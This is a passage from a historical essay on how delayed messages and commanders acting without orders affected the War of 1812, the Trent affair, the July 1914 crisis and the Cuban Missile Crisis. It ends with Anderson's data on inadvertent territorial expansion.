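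| News | Sent | Received | Time taken | What had happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain will suspend its trade restrictions | London, 16 June 1812 | Washington, August 1812 | About eight weeks | The United States had declared war |
| Envoys have signed the Treaty of Ghent | Ghent, 24 December 1814 | Washington, 14 February 1815 | 52 days | The Battle of New Orleans |
| An American captain has seized two men from the Trent | Off Cuba, 8 November 1861 | London, 27 November 1861 | 19 days | No fighting |
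| Britain demands their release | London, 1 December 1861 | Washington, 18 December 1861 | 17 days | Britain had begun reinforcing Canada |
| Russia is mobilising its whole army | St Petersburg, about 6 p.m., 30 July 1914 | Berlin, shortly before noon, 31 July 1914 | About 18 hours | Russian mobilisation was under way |

### The War of 1812

The United States had two main maritime complaints against Britain. The Orders in Council restricted neutral trade with Napoleon's Europe, and the Royal Navy seized American ships that broke them. The navy also took sailors off American ships by force, a practice called impressment. On 16 June 1812 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, told the House of Commons that the government would suspend the Orders. The next day the US Senate voted for war by 19 to 13, and President James Madison signed the declaration on 18 June. Britain formally revoked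 the Orders on 23 June without knowing that it was at war.

A telegraph would have brought Castlereagh's announcement to Washington the day before the Senate voted, and the vote would have been tied if three senators had changed sides. Faster news might well have postponed the declaration. Whether it would have prevented the war is less clear, because the same news did not stop the war when it did arrive. Sir George Prevost, the governor of British North America, proposed a truce after he heard of the repeal. The American general Henry Dearborn accepted on 9 August without consulting Washington. Madison refused to confirm the truce because Britain had not given up impressment, and it ended in early September. Still, a government may find it harder to abandon a war it has just declared than to postpone declaring one.

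Before Dearborn used his discretion to stop fighting, a British captain, Charles Roberts, had used his own to attack. Roberts's orders let him choose between attack and defence, and on 17 July he captured Fort Mackinac on Lake Huron. Slow communication gave an advantage to the side whose messenger travelled faster, and the American commander at the fort had not yet heard that the two countries were at war.

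The Battle of New Orleans, on 8 January 1815, is the best-known case of fighting after a peace agreement. British and American envoys had signed the Treaty of Ghent fifteen days earlier. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured in a frontal assault, and the Americans lost fewer than a hundred. But the two countries were still legally at war, because the treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it. The US Senate approved it on 16 February, two days after the text reached Washington.

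In October 1814 the British war secretary, Lord Bathurst, told the army's commander to continue operations even if he heard that a treaty had been signed, and to stop only on official word that the president had ratified it. News of the signing at Ghent would therefore probably not have stopped the assault on New Orleans, even if a fast ship had brought it in time. A telegraph might have, since the Senate could have received the terms before the end of December and approved them as quickly as it later did. The deaths there are the clearest example of harm from slow communication in the war, although the battle did not change the terms of peace.

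### The Trent affair

Slow messages probably helped to keep the peace in 1861. Early in the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy learned that two envoys from the rebel Confederacy, James Mason and John Slidell, were sailing to Europe on a British mail steamer, the Trent. On 8 November, acting without orders, he stopped the ship off Cuba with two warning shots and took the envoys off. He let the Trent sail on instead of taking it before a court, which weakened the legal case for seizing the envoys.

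The news reached London on 27 November and caused outrage. The cabinet drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, persuaded ministers to soften it so that the American government could say Wilkes had acted without instructions. In the United States, crowds celebrated Wilkes and the House of Representatives voted to thank him. The British demand arrived on 18 December, forty days after the seizure. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, discussed it informally with Secretary of State William Seward before presenting it officially on 23 December. The demand gave the United States seven days to answer. Abraham Lincoln's cabinet met on 25 and 26 December and agreed to release the envoys.

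If a transatlantic cable had been working, the British demand could have reached Lincoln in November, and he would have had to give way while the public was still celebrating the envoys' capture. Ministers in London might also have sent their first draft before Prince Albert saw it. The time messages took to cross the Atlantic gave both governments a pause without either having to request one. The captain had also acted without orders, so Lincoln could give up the envoys without disowning a decision of his own.

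Delay was only one reason the Trent crisis ended peacefully. The Union was poorly placed to fight a second war, and Britain used the same weeks to send about 11,000 troops to Canada, which made its demand harder to refuse. Time to think reduces the danger of a crisis only if forces stay still in the meantime. The delay in the Trent crisis was unusually safe because Wilkes's action was over. The Trent had sailed on, the envoys were in a fort in Boston, and no British and American squadrons were manoeuvring against each other while letters crossed the Atlantic. In 1815, by contrast, two armies faced each other outside New Orleans and could fight on any day before news of the peace arrived.

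### July 1914: messages in hours, armies in motion

The crisis that led to the First World War began slowly, and its participants then deliberately sped it up. A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, but Austria-Hungary did not give Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July. It then allowed 48 hours for a reply. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, explains that Vienna timed the delivery for just after the French president, Raymond Poincaré, had sailed home from a visit to Russia, so that France and Russia, which were allies, would find it hard to agree on a response. Poincaré did not land until 29 July.

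Russia backed Serbia and on 26 July began a "period preparatory to war", a set of measures short of full mobilisation. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and moving them by rail to the frontier. When the Tsar approved his ministers' plan for a partial mobilisation, he added "and Baltic" to the list of fleets. Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, cites this as an example of almost accidental escalation, because the Baltic fleet faced Germany and no minister warned the Tsar how Berlin would see it. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany cited Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic when he insisted on bringing his own fleet home.

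On 28 July 1914, the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply, almost three days after Serbia had delivered it, and wrote that "every reason for war drops away". He proposed a "Halt in Belgrade", in which Austria would occupy territory near the Serbian capital until Serbia kept its promises. According to Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not pass on the Kaiser's full message to Vienna, leaving out his view that the grounds for war had gone. Austria declared war on Serbia that day. Žukas leaves open whether the Austrians ignored the Kaiser's wish or never received it.

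British diplomats took up a similar idea, the "Halt in Belgrade", which became a key part of British policy, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*. But it did not fit the Austrian war plan, because the army no longer intended to cross the Danube and reach the city quickly, as it had in earlier wars. Rauchensteiner notes that its main force was to attack from Bosnia, through wooded mountains and gorges in the west.

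**29 July.** Faster communication allowed Germany to send Russia two conflicting messages on one day. The Kaiser and Tsar Nicholas II, cousins by marriage who wrote to each other as "Willy" and "Nicky", began exchanging telegrams in the early hours. In their first two messages, which crossed, the Tsar asked the Kaiser to restrain Austria and the Kaiser offered to encourage an agreement. According to the texts in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, the Tsar complained that evening that the German ambassador had delivered an official message "in a very different tone" from the Kaiser's, and suggested sending the dispute to the international court at The Hague.

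The telegrams did briefly change Russia's mobilisation. Nicholas had signed an order for general mobilisation, but he read a message from the Kaiser late that night and withdrew the order shortly before officials were due to send it out. Russia went back to mobilising only against Austria.

At 1:20 a.m. on 30 July 1914, the Tsar tried to reassure the Kaiser by explaining that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier. This angered the Kaiser, who now believed that Russia had been preparing while he mediated. At 3 a.m., after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, finally pressed Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement.

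Russian generals objected that partial mobilisation would wreck their plans for a general one. According to an account quoted in *Russian Mobilization*, they reasoned that if Germany joined the war the day after Russia mobilised thirteen corps against Austria, Russia would be unable to defend its frontiers in Poland and opposite East Prussia. That afternoon the Tsar gave way. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, telephoned the chief of staff and told him to give his orders, smash the telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. Sazonov wanted to prevent the Tsar from using a fast link to change his mind again, as he had once before.

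While the German chancellor, Bethmann, pressed Austria to negotiate, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, undermined him by wiring Austria's army chief, "Mobilize at once against Russia. Germany will mobilize." Vienna thus received conflicting advice from Germany's civilian and military leaders.

On 31 July 1914, news of the Russian general mobilisation reached Berlin shortly before noon, and Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop. In his boldest offer, made the same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if France and Russia refused a reasonable German proposal. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought that Grey had probably not drafted this telegram when Berlin heard about the Russian order. The Austrian emperor also turned down mediation as too late, because Russia had mobilised and his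 own troops were marching on Serbia, according to HISTORY.com's *Kaiser Wilhelm and Czar Nicholas exchange frantic telegrams, trying to avoid WWI* (2009).

On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, the Kaiser signed the German mobilisation order. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London, who had misunderstood Grey, suggesting that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying to would produce a rabble without supplies.

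The Kaiser could not redirect his army, but he could stop part of it. The German plan called for troops to occupy neutral Luxembourg immediately on mobilisation to secure its railways, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Initial Border and*. Wilhelm ordered them to halt, but one company had already seized a railway station in Luxembourg before the order reached it, and officers soon arrived by car to call it back. After a telegram from King George V cleared up the misunderstanding, Wilhelm told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want", in the version given by Historydraft's *World War 1*. German troops returned to Luxembourg the day after the recall.

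The telegraph had cut transit times from weeks to hours, yet officials still acted on old information because events now changed within hours too. Žukas cites research by the historian David Nickles finding that the volume of telegrams made decisions harder in the ministries receiving them. The French ambassador in St Petersburg wrote on 27 July 1914 that the messages and calls were making his head spin. Three days earlier he had promised Russia French support without first asking Paris, so even a diplomat with a telegraph could commit his government before it had decided.

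### Holsti's count of the documents

Leaders in late July 1914 wrote as if they were running out of time, and Holsti tried to measure this using the published diplomatic records of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders read messages between senior policymakers and marked statements about time and about the choices open to each government. Their reliability score was 0.87, where 1 means complete agreement.

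Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, so the early periods covered more time than the late ones. He then ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions, adjusting for the volume of documents. To test whether the periods before 29 July differed from those between 29 July and 4 August by more than chance would explain, he counted how often a period in one group ranked ahead of a period in the other.

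References to time became more prominent as the crisis worsened. Leaders also tended to describe their own actions as forced on them while seeing real choices for their opponents. The Kaiser wrote "Then I must mobilize too!" and told the Tsar that he still had the power to avert disaster. Grey thought mediation could begin if Germany would "press the button", while the Kaiser thought Grey could keep the peace by telling France and Russia not to mobilise.

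Such statements might have been written to shift the blame. Holsti checked the most private papers, including the Kaiser's marginal notes on dispatches, and found that they did not differ materially from the rest. This makes pure propaganda unlikely, though people also justify themselves in private. A harder problem is that the leaders may have been right that time was short. Ultimatums were expiring and armies were moving, so more frequent references to time do not by themselves show that stress had distorted anyone's judgement.

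Holsti's best evidence of distortion is leaders' beliefs about enemy weapons. No country in 1914 could have destroyed another's ability to fight back in a single rapid blow, but in the last week leaders increasingly believed that their opponents could and intended to. They had more time to decide than they thought. Holsti concluded that the ability to delay a response helps only if leaders see that waiting is worthwhile and believe that their opponents see it too. This is close to Schelling's point about reciprocal fear.

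Van Evera (1984) argues that by 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars. A general who holds this mistaken view will count every lost day as a serious defeat.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* is the best-known statement of the view that mobilisation plans forced the powers into war in 1914. All the plans depended on railways, and Taylor argued that this flaw, above all in the German plan, made war unavoidable once the first army moved. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so it could not let Russia mobilise for long. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* gave a similar account, in which heads of state tried to step back but military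 schedules forced them to go on.

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum that includes replies from two critics, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders knew what mobilisation was likely to set off. The Russians tried to keep their early measures secret, which would have made no sense if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears while the army prepared. On 30 July 1914 the French advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations but to continue them. These governments managed the timetable as part of their policy and knew they might provoke Germany.

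German generals pressed for action largely because their intelligence was detecting the Russian preparations. On 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was getting worse "from day to day". The timetable did put pressure on Berlin, but that pressure came from a choice made in St Petersburg in reaction to choices made in Vienna and Berlin. Herwig, in *The Marne, 1914*, adds that no government mentioned an inexorable military timetable, even in passing, when it decided for war.

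Trachtenberg also objects on theoretical grounds to Tuchman's assumption that diplomacy would have produced a settlement if the armies had not interrupted it. Germany had held to a hard line because its leaders thought Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann changed course only when he learned that Russia was mobilising against Austria. Diplomacy therefore began because of the same military measures that later cut it short. Before then, no capital had given much thought to terms that might satisfy Austria and leave Serbia independent.

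He gives the timetables some weight. He calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process "largely correct", as long as it is not taken too far. Russia moved too fast militarily, Britain's diplomacy was too slow, and Germany showed interest in a settlement only at the very end. He thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently.

Both critics in Jervis and colleagues think he is too easy on Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. If Copeland is right, the order in which armies mobilised matters little, and faster messages would have changed nothing. Stephen Schuker accepts that French and Russian officers also talked of fighting sooner rather than later, but says that only Germany's governing elite acted on such ideas.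 Mombauer is closer to these critics than to Taylor, concluding that leaders in Vienna and Berlin created the crisis on purpose and that Vienna had ruled out a purely diplomatic success as worthless.

Timetables therefore better explain why late changes of mind failed, and the evidence does not support the claim that they caused the war by themselves. The Tsar could recall the general mobilisation on 29 July because nobody had yet sent out the order. After 30 July he would have had to stop an operation already running across an empire. The Austrian army also had a deadline. According to Rauchensteiner, its chief, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, could reroute his trains only until the fifth day of mobilisation, so he had to know by then whether Russia would fight. Such plans resemble predelegation in one respect. A ruler gave a single approval, and thousands of officers then carried out steps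 that he had never considered individually.

### What archives can show about cause

Archives can show when a clerk sent a telegram, when a minister read it and what the army had done by then. Historians can use this sequence to reject some explanations, such as the idea that Grey's offer of 31 July could have prevented a Russian order issued the day before. The sequence cannot show what Bethmann or the Tsar would have done if the offer had come a week earlier. Historians have to infer that from what each man wanted, and they still disagree about what the German government wanted.

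The documents also need careful reading because their writers knew that others might publish them. Bethmann, who drafted the Kaiser's first telegram to the Tsar, was by Žukas's account already concerned about who would bear responsibility for a war. The German historian Fritz Fischer regarded the Kaiser's messages as theatre meant to make Russia look like the aggressor, while Albertini thought the exchange was a real part of decision-making. Both could be right, since a telegram can be a sincere attempt at peace and also a useful record if the attempt fails.

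Choosing famous wars as cases creates a bias because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Suppose historians had full records of forty crises, four of which became wars. If important messages arrived late in three of the four wars and in 27 of the 36 peaceful crises, the share would be 75 per cent in both groups, and crises with late messages would have been no more likely to become wars. A historian who studied only the four wars could not discover this, and might conclude that delay was dangerous.

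Many of the missing cases fall in the years before 1914, when the great powers used conferences and mediation in what Mombauer describes as a run of "avoided wars". *Beginning the Great War* (Mulligan, Otte and Röhl, 2014) discusses why the July crisis ended differently from earlier Balkan crises. The telegraph and the railway were also part of those earlier crises, so neither alone can explain why 1914 ended in war. The difference was that several governments had become more willing to risk it.

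*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compares the 1914 crisis with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which stayed peaceful, by examining how newspapers and diplomats reported each side's statements. In 1914, British and German writers increasingly exaggerated the other side's talk of power and played down their own, which raised the sense of threat. American and Soviet newspapers showed a contrasting pattern in 1962, although messages between the two governments also arrived hours late. Two crises are too few to separate perception from everything else that differed between them, above all nuclear weapons. Holsti saw the same limit in his own work. He added that a pattern found in only one crisis in ten might lead a social scientist to reject a hypothesis but should still worry a government with nuclear weapons.

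## Local decisions and delayed messages in the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 26 October 1962 a letter from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took more than eleven hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. News of Russia's mobilisation had taken about eighteen hours to reach Berlin in 1914, so diplomatic messages had not become much faster. The next day, two Soviet generals in Cuba had about five minutes to decide whether to shoot down an American aircraft. Both governments have since released telegrams, orders and ships' logs, so historians can compare what leaders wanted with what their forces were doing at the same hour.

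The crisis began on 14 October, when an American U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". The US Navy began to enforce it two days later. American forces also prepared to invade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

### Who could fire what

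General Issa Pliyev commanded almost 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2013), only Moscow could order the use of the ballistic missiles that had alarmed Kennedy, and the crews probably could not fire them without codes from there. Pliyev also had 98 warheads for shorter-range tactical weapons (cruise missiles, Luna rockets and bombers), which his officers could physically use on their own.

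Historians still dispute whether the officers had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. In September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing Pliyev to use them against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. The order closely resembled Eisenhower's predelegation, but the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally. *Warsaw Pact*, an article on Soviet nuclear command, maintains that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis.

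Moscow's written instructions restricted the use of nuclear weapons. On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but without the missile forces or any nuclear warheads. At 4:30 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October, he "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). The National Security Archive takes his insistence as indirect evidence that officers in Cuba thought they already had permission. But Malinovsky wrote that he was confirming a ban, and he might well have been repeating an existing rule because he was worried.

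By then, at least on paper, Moscow had put preventing unauthorized nuclear use ahead of ensuring that its forces could fire. If an American attack had cut Pliyev off from Moscow, he would have had no authority to use his nuclear weapons. His officers might have disobeyed that rule if American troops had come ashore, and the National Security Archive thinks they would in all likelihood have fired the weapons in the first salvo. But General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, calls their use "the beginning of the end" in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

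Pliyev had more freedom with ordinary anti-aircraft missiles. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that Pliyev told Moscow on 26 October that he would use all his air defences if the Americans struck. Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved, but they had not given him permission to shoot at aircraft that were only taking photographs.

Four Soviet submarines were also approaching Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo, and accounts conflict on when their captains were allowed to fire it. The National Security Archive (2012) reports oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the submarine. *Cuban Missile Crisis Comes to the Front*, from a website about an American destroyer, lists an order from Moscow as another condition that would have been enough on its own. Yet Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile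 Crisis*, recount that when the captain of submarine B-130 ordered his nuclear torpedo prepared, the officer guarding it told him it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. They add that the captain privately had no intention of firing it, because the explosion would also have destroyed his own submarine.

American naval commanders had orders to track the submarines but not to attack them. On 23 October the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, instructed the navy to signal them to surface by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Kennedy told his advisers the next morning that he did not want the first American attack to be on a Russian submarine. McNamara answered that delaying an attack could also be dangerous, because a submarine near the blockade line threatened American destroyers. Neither man knew that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.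 A Pentagon spokesman said publicly that day that the navy would act against submarines that ignored the signal, so a Soviet captain had reason to expect worse than the navy's orders allowed.

In Europe, NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, used his discretion to do less than Washington wanted. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Marxist History*, he refused to put NATO forces on the higher alert that American forces had adopted worldwide. According to his diary, British prime minister Harold Macmillan had reminded Norstad that mobilisation had sometimes caused war.

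### 27 October

Clocks in Havana were an hour behind Washington's that day, and clocks in Moscow were seven hours ahead. The times below are Washington's.

Pliyev's troops had stayed awake all night waiting for an air attack. At about 9 a.m., heavy rain made an attack seem less likely, and he ordered his units to fire only if the Americans attacked them directly. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, went to rest. Soon after 10 a.m., Soviet radar crews detected a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. He photographed Soviet positions for more than an hour while regimental commanders asked for permission to shoot.

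The decision fell to two of Pliyev's deputies, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz. Both knew that Pliyev had forbidden anyone to fire at American aircraft without his direct order, but they could not reach him. Grechko pointed out that Washington would have the photographs within hours. When the radar operator warned that the aircraft would leave in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down and told Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it." The shootdown killed Anderson, and Malinovsky later put the time at 6:20 p.m. in Moscow, or 11:20 a.m. in Washington.

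Grechko and Garbuz faced a deadline because the aircraft's photographs would be valuable to an enemy they expected to attack soon. They were not under fire, and the aircraft carried no bombs. Less than two hours earlier, Malinovsky had sent a telegram tightening control over nuclear weapons in Cuba, but it did not cover the conventional missiles that could start a war.

Around midday another U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby, lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over Chukotka in the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Nobody had ordered the intrusion, but Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for a last reconnaissance before an attack. Maultsby got back to Alaska without either side firing.

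News of Anderson's death reached Kennedy's advisers during a meeting that afternoon. Kennedy called it "much [more] of an escalation by them", and McNamara agreed. Kennedy then asked how the shootdown fitted with the letter he had received from Khrushchev the night before, and McNamara said he didn't know. They were trying to find a single policy behind Khrushchev's letter and a shootdown he had not ordered.

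On 23 October, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if the enemy shot down a U-2, they would expect to destroy the missile site responsible. Kennedy delegated the decision to McNamara in case the president could not be reached and the evidence of an attack was clear. When a U-2 was shot down on 27 October, Kennedy was available to decide, and he chose to wait. He did not rule out a strike if the Soviets fired on American aircraft again.

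That evening Kennedy offered a settlement. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its ballistic missiles from Turkey if the arrangement stayed secret. The president's formal letter left Washington at 8:05 p.m. At about the same time, American destroyers were waiting in the Atlantic for submarine B-59 to run out of power.

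### What happened on B-59

The U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book* (1962) for the destroyer USS Beale records the American side of the encounter. At 4:59 p.m., ship's time, the crew dropped five hand grenades to challenge a submarine and got no response. They tried sonar signals at 5:10. A second destroyer, USS Cony, dropped five more grenades at 5:29, according to a National Security Archive chronology. The submarine surfaced at 8:50, and two minutes later aircraft began illuminating and photographing it.

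*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* is the best-known account from inside the submarine. Orlov, who commanded the radio-interception team on board, recalled that the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was between 45 and 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact headquarters. After about four hours of explosions, he ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have begun. He then calmed down, consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

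His figure of four hours is close to the log, in which the submarine surfaced three hours and 51 minutes after the first grenades. This makes him more credible on what the crew endured, but it doesn't support the torpedo order, which does not appear in any known record from 1962.

| Claim about B-59 | Evidence | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American ships dropped explosive signals and the submarine surfaced that evening | Destroyers' logs | 1962 |
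| It carried a nuclear torpedo | Soviet plan for one torpedo per submarine, and officers' later accounts | 1962 and after |
| American aircraft fired cannon past it | Arkhipov's talk | 1997 |
| Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | Orlov and other submariners | 1995 and after |
| Arkhipov helped to stop him | Orlov, and the captain of another submarine | 1995 and after |

The witnesses also disagree about when Savitsky lost his temper. Orlov places it under water. In an interview described by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, placed it after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky was on the conning tower, took the American searchlights and gunfire for an attack, and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed him. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called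 Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Ketov was not on board, so his account is second-hand. In 2002, Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, so Ketov seems to have changed his mind by his 2012 interview. Two more of B-59's officers later supported the story, but neither they nor Orlov saw what happened on the conning tower.

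Arkhipov, the one man known to have been there and to have spoken in public, did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk. He did say that an aircraft had blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and then fired past the submarine. A captain might have dived by instinct at that moment, he said, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 also left out any incident involving the torpedo. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders wanted to keep it secret, but they would also have left it out if it had never happened.

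Savitsky probably spoke of using the torpedo, since several submariners reported it even though their navy strongly wanted to suppress the story. How close he came to firing is unknown. Popular accounts in which Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch in a vote among three officers go beyond what either Orlov or Ketov said.

Accounts also conflict over whether the submarines received the American warning. The State Department sent the surfacing procedure to Moscow and other governments, and according to the National Security Archive chronology, the submarines received it from their headquarters on 25 October. The Archive also reports that their commanders said in later interviews that they never received it. B-59 surfaced heading east, as the procedure required, but east was also roughly the way home, so its heading does not show that the captain knew the procedure. Even a captain who knew it might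 not have recognised the signal. An American officer who took part in the hunt later admitted that his "signaling" charges might have sounded very different to the men below.

### Letters, radio and the hot line

Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 4:45 p.m., or 9:45 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in parts, and the State Department did not have the whole text until after 9 p.m. Washington time. Messages from Washington to Moscow were no quicker. Dobrynin recalled that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger, who took them away by bicycle.

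The next day Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his second letter, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy learned of it that morning from a news agency report. Broadcasting the letter saved hours, but it turned a bargaining position into a public demand, which is one reason Kennedy's concession on Turkey had to be secret. Kennedy released his own reply to the press as he sent it. On 28 October Khrushchev announced, again by radio, that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The broadcast began at 9 a.m. in Washington, about 14 hours after Kennedy's letter left (the clocks there had gone back an hour overnight). An hour before the broadcast, Malinovsky had told Pliyev to start dismantling the missiles.

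To avoid such delays, the two governments agreed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link for emergencies, which opened on 30 August. The "hot line" was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone. Written text gave translators exact words to work from and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

In October 1962, a direct link between Washington and Moscow would have been most useful during Maultsby's flight. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev within minutes that a single unarmed aircraft had lost its way. The two leaders could also have bargained over the missiles in Turkey quickly and privately, without using Radio Moscow.

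The hot line would have helped much less with the shootdown. Malinovsky dated his written report on it 10:45 a.m. on 28 October, more than sixteen hours after the event. If Kennedy had asked for an explanation on the afternoon of the 27th, Khrushchev might have had none to give, and a truthful denial that he had ordered the attack might have sounded like an excuse. A link between capitals also could not have helped Savitsky, who could not reach his own headquarters. The hot line shortened the delay between the two leaders but not the delays inside each chain of command.

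Faster messages might also have had a drawback. Kennedy's letter left Washington at about three in the morning Moscow time. Before replying, Khrushchev had time to learn of the shootdown and consult the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling body. A president who expected an answer within the hour might have read the same silence as a refusal.

### Why escalation stopped

Bouchard asks what keeps a local clash from spreading once leaders have lost control of it. The shootdown fits his definition of decoupling better than anything else on 27 October, because two generals deliberately exceeded their orders and national leaders would have decided otherwise. Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty" because an agreement to avert an attack was emerging. The generals could not have known about the agreement. The rebuke was also mild for a breach that could have started a war, and it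 went to Pliyev, who had not given the order to fire.

The hunt for B-59 posed a different kind of danger because the American crews were following instructions. McNamara had authorised the signalling charges, and Kennedy had discussed them. Closer presidential control would have made little difference unless the president had also known what the submarine carried and how the charges sounded inside it.

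The shootdown did not lead to wider fighting because leaders on both sides held back. If Kennedy had followed the plan of 23 October, American aircraft would have bombed a Soviet missile site, and Pliyev had Moscow's permission to answer an air strike with all his air defences. Khrushchev was also looking for a way out. His aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that Khrushchev was alarmed to learn that a middle-ranking officer had ordered the missile fired, and Plokhy argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that fear of losing control became a key reason for accepting Kennedy's terms. It was probably not the main reason, since Khrushchev had offered to bargain in both letters before the shootdown, but the news may have made him settle sooner. But he also told the Presidium that he had issued orders for a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked.

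Neither leader knew what was happening inside B-59, so neither can take credit for the outcome there. If the recollections are right, caution on the scene mattered most. Norstad and the guard on B-130's torpedo also held back without a leader telling them to. But Grechko and Garbuz, who were also on the scene, had more time and were under less physical strain than Savitsky, and they fired. October 1962 therefore gives little support to a general claim that local officers are more careful or more reckless than their governments.

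Which officers were present was a matter of luck. Pliyev, who had ordered his men to hold fire, was resting when the request came, and Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines. In Ketov's account, a blocked stairway also helped. Burr and Blanton cite Bouchard's view that the biggest danger at sea was an accident, such as an unintended torpedo launch, which good judgement could not have reversed.

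The peaceful ending does not prove that the controls on either side were adequate. If the shootdown, Maultsby's flight and the hunt for B-59 had each carried an independent 10 per cent risk of war (a hypothetical figure), the combined risk would have been about 27 per cent, and peace would still have been the likely outcome.

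## Commanders who acted ahead of their governments, and how often it happens

The Soviet generals in Cuba shot down one aircraft against orders, but other officers have conquered whole provinces without asking their governments. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson calls this "inadvertent expansion". In *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (2022), he found that nearly 25 per cent of important cases of great power expansion were inadvertent. His book *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024), which uses a slightly updated version of the same data, gives 55 cases out of 251, or 22 per cent.

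### How Anderson counted

Anderson listed the territories that great powers gained between 1816 and 2014. He included a gain only if the state used coercion, took foreign land that someone else inhabited or claimed, meant to keep it, and succeeded. He then looked for who had ordered each one. He classed a gain as intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had approved it in advance, and as inadvertent only if one primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that no such leader had approved it.

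The expansion was inadvertent only for the government, since the officers, governors or adventurers involved knew what they were doing. The cases therefore show how often agents exceeded their authority, but not what happened when they used it properly. The level of violence also varied widely, and about 45 per cent of the cases were annexations, achieved mainly by diplomacy. The territories ranged from Pacific islands to Manchuria, which had 30 million people.

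Anderson found that 22 per cent of successful conquests and annexations began without approval. This is compatible with Bouchard's view that deliberate disobedience is extremely rare, because Anderson's data cover only territories that changed hands. They leave out the many colonial officers who obeyed orders and seized nothing, so the figure does not measure the chance that a particular commander will disobey.

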